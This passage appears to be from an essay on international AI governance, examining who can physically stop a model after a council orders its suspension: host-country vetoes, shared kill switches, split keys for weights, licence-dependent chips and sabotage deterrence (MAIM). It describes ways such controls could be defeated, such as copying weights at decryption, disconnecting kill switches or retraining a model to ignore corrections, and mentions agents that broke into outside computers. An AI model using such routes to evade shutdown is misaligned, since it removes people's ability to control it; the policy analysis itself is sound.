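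The second column of dates is more realistic. OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until 20 July, so before then even a council with perfect voting rules would not have known which model to suspend. Requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, and to search those records as soon as another company reports an attack, might have saved more time than a faster vote.

A late decision could still have been useful. The council might have kept the agents off while inspectors looked for copies or checked whether the company had fixed the fault. A few days of debate would have mattered less at that stage, provided the agents stayed off.

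For attacks that last hours or days, the first response has to come from somebody who can act without a council vote. A treaty could require every developer that might be responsible to disconnect its agents while investigators look for the source. In July 2026, this requirement might have contained the attack before investigators traced it, but it could also have interrupted work at several companies whose agents were not involved.

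## Who can physically stop the AI

Suppose the council in the suspension case has no vetoes and votes eleven to four to suspend the model. The order is valid, but the model keeps running in the host's data centres until somebody there switches it off, and that person is subject to the host's laws.

### After the host loses the vote

The host country can forbid the company to comply with the council's order, and its courts can punish engineers who obey it. A government that can restrict access to a company's models, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026, could also order the company to leave a model on. Majority voting would let the council issue more orders, but the host could block each one the same way, so it has an effective veto under any voting rule.

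If the company also rents data centres in other member countries, those governments can shut them down. This reduces how many people can use the model but doesn't stop it, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. The company could announce that it had complied while the host country's army kept a copy.

A corrigible model would not solve this problem. Even if it were designed to accept the council's corrections, the company or anyone else holding its weights could block the council's messages or retrain the model to ignore them.

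The council would find it even harder to get the model retrained against the host's wishes. Cutting the power stops a model, but retraining it requires engineers who know how it works, and most of them are probably in the host country. Proposals for shared physical control therefore deal mainly with stopping models or preventing them from starting.

### Shared switches and split keys

The international AGI project that William MacAskill proposes for Forethought would divide control of the machines, as well as the votes, among its founding countries. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill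 wants the switches and the encryption to guard against the United States taking over the data centres after the project creates AGI. His draft treaty divides up the data centres but has no clause on switches or keys, so governments would still have to negotiate those.

Spreading out the data centres is only a partial safeguard against a host country taking control of the AI. If the United States seized the half of the project's computing power on its own soil, losing the other half would slow the training of a new model, but it could probably still run an existing one.

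The encryption would be a stronger safeguard. Cryptographers can split a key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it, while five reveal nothing. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock the weights, so any four could block it. Despite its majority of the votes, the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any six of the other founders could unlock them without it. By Coleman's measure, the founders' power to unlock the model would be about 25%, which is the share of all possible combinations of founders that include at least six.

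If any one of the nine founders could use the kill switch alone, the model would keep running in only one of the 512 possible combinations of their choices, the one in which none of them used it. MacAskill does not say whether "access" to the switch means that one founder could act alone. It could also mean that several leaders, or even all nine, had to act together. If all nine had to, the United States could prevent a shutdown by refusing to take part.

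Suppose each founder has a 2% chance each year of using the switch wrongly, because of a mistake or to put pressure on the others. If any one founder can stop the model, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 17%. If two have to act together, it falls to about 1%. But a founder that alone saw a real danger would then have to persuade another government before it could stop the model.

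Both safeguards also have a physical weak point. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy the weights at that moment. If four founders later changed their minds, they could not lock a copy already taken. A government that had seized a data centre could also disconnect the kill switch. To prevent this, engineers would have to make the chips stop unless they regularly received permission to continue.

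### Chips that need several signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could work this way. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor, which would check everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a ban on training a model above a certain size without safety tests. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

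*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several governments might share the power to shut down AI chips. In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules installed on the chips. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version locks down. This forces owners to install new rules, but if extending the old rules also required every signature, any one state could shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. The design therefore lets a smaller share of the states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones.

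With three states, any two could extend the rules, so no state alone could block an extension to force concessions from the others. Two states could still together refuse to extend the rules until the third gave them what they wanted. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority change the rules. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, because the others might otherwise slow down a type of chip or model that one country relied on. Their prediction supports the premise that great powers will insist on a veto, but it concerns governments that have never negotiated such a system. They also consider accepting a veto over the operation of the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone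 and should need the consent of all the major powers.

The host's position in the suspension case would depend on who had to license the chips. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of those states refused. If the host were one of them, it could keep its model running by signing the licence itself, which would give it a formal veto over the suspension. If every state had to sign, any rival of the host among them could stop the model by refusing.

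A state could also escape the rules by making ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie think this would happen gradually enough for others to react, and they note that no country can currently make the most advanced chips alone. They worry more about a state that secretly finds a way round the protections. It could free its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would free everyone else's or repair the flaw. Its veto, meant to protect it from abuse, would then help it dominate the others.

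They use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement of this kind. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of U. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe, a state will keep the agreement when:

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If a state values winning at 1.5 and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10%, it will keep the agreement unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If it values winning at 2, the threshold falls to 56%. In the model, defeat by a rival and a global catastrophe both have a value of zero. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, and that this could make breaking the agreement more tempting than it is in the model.

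Chips that enforce rules could give a state that escaped the restrictions an advantage in a race, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement might last longer if the chips only reported what they were doing. Each government could then respond to cheating at once. But chips that only report could not stop a model whose host had defied the council.

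### What engineers have built

Nobody has yet built chips that several governments jointly control. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run. He rates the idea as speculative. Designers would still have to decide who holds the keys, who chooses the governments that must approve a run, and what happens if one of them doesn't respond.

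Off-switches inside chips are somewhat closer. Ansari classes them as needing research and development. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits are spread across a chip, and each controls something the chip needs to work. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down with use, and only a new signed licence can top it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit causes faults that make the chip useless. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

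Some of the components already exist in Nvidia's H100 chip, which has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine and can prove to an outside computer how it is configured. But Nvidia built these features to protect customers' data, and a government that owns the building where the chips are kept can spend months attacking one with laboratory equipment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that current protections of this kind were not made to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable opponents. It recommends developing a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside. Such a device could stop anyone from copying the weights while the model runs, but it is still a proposal.

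*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a separate security device beside an existing chip might take only a couple of years to develop, while one built into the chip might take three to five. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips will keep running for years after the new ones go on sale, with few or no guarantees. A council founded in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on the host's cooperation.

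Governments might also reject remote shutdown once it worked. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, since many states would not accept a switch that gave another country power over their computers. Requiring several countries to agree to any shutdown would make the switch less threatening, but he found no detailed design for this.

### Sabotage as an informal veto

A state that has neither a vote nor a key may still be able to stop a rival's project by damaging it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will act to stop a rival from building AI far more capable than people, because the rival might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it. Each power would threaten to sabotage any such project, which would deter the others from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),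 by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage gives any state able to carry it out an informal veto. A state that hosts a dangerous model can use its effective veto to defy a council's order, but a rival's threat might still persuade it to stop. This weakens the premise that the AI can't be stopped once a veto-holder objects, though sabotage is much more dangerous than a vote.

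For the threat to work, governments must know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. A government might needlessly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a breakthrough in algorithms because it was watching data centres. In January 2025, senior American officials said the abilities of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached it.

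Uncertainty can also push governments to act early, because each side has a reason to attack first if it thinks the other may be about to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably only delay a determined project. A government that wanted to stop one completely might have to threaten much wider attacks, which could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but warns that if better security made projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of military strikes would be left.

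Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to build such systems and would exist without MAIM. They think conflict would be less likely if governments gave clear warnings and responded gradually than if they were frightened and had no agreed way to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a military response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. In their view, states that can threaten each other's projects will have a reason to accept inspections.

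Governments would worry about a rival's project with or without a theory of deterrence, but vague limits are riskier when neither side can see what the other is doing. An attack on a power grid is obvious, but a research project nearing a dangerous threshold may look much like any other. An AI council could help by giving both sides the same inspectors' report, though a country hosting a project might share Iran's fear of inspection.

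Sabotage would be a poor way to enforce the order in the suspension case. Hendrycks and his colleagues discuss sabotaging projects that threaten a country's survival, and few governments would risk a war over agents that had broken into some outside computers. An attack on the data centres would also cut off hospitals and banks before they had time to switch to another system. Most of the council's fifteen members would lack the means to make a credible threat, so the informal veto would belong mainly to the great powers.

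### Making the chips follow the vote

If engineers could build reliable chips with shared licences, the council could make the chips follow its voting rule. Suppose suspending a model takes nine of the fifteen members' votes, and the model's chips need a new licence every week. The licence should then require seven signatures. If nine members refuse to sign, only six are left and the chips stop. If eight refuse, the other seven can keep the model running. The host could no longer defeat a lawful order by telling the company to ignore it.

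If the licence needed any number of signatures other than seven, the chips would enforce a different voting rule from the treaty's. With eight, eight members could stop the model by refusing to sign, without winning a vote. With six, the members who had lost a vote to suspend the model could keep it running. Even with seven, a government that missed the weekly deadline would in effect be voting to suspend, so the council would need a rule for members who did not respond.

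This design would take away the host's effective veto, so the host might push harder for a formal one. A great power might accept majority voting on a council whose orders it could ignore, but demand a veto if the council could switch off its data centres. Solving the technical problem could therefore make voting rules harder for the founders to negotiate.

The council would still have to decide when to use the chips. In the suspension case, if seven members believe the host rather than the inspectors, they will sign the licence and the model will keep running.
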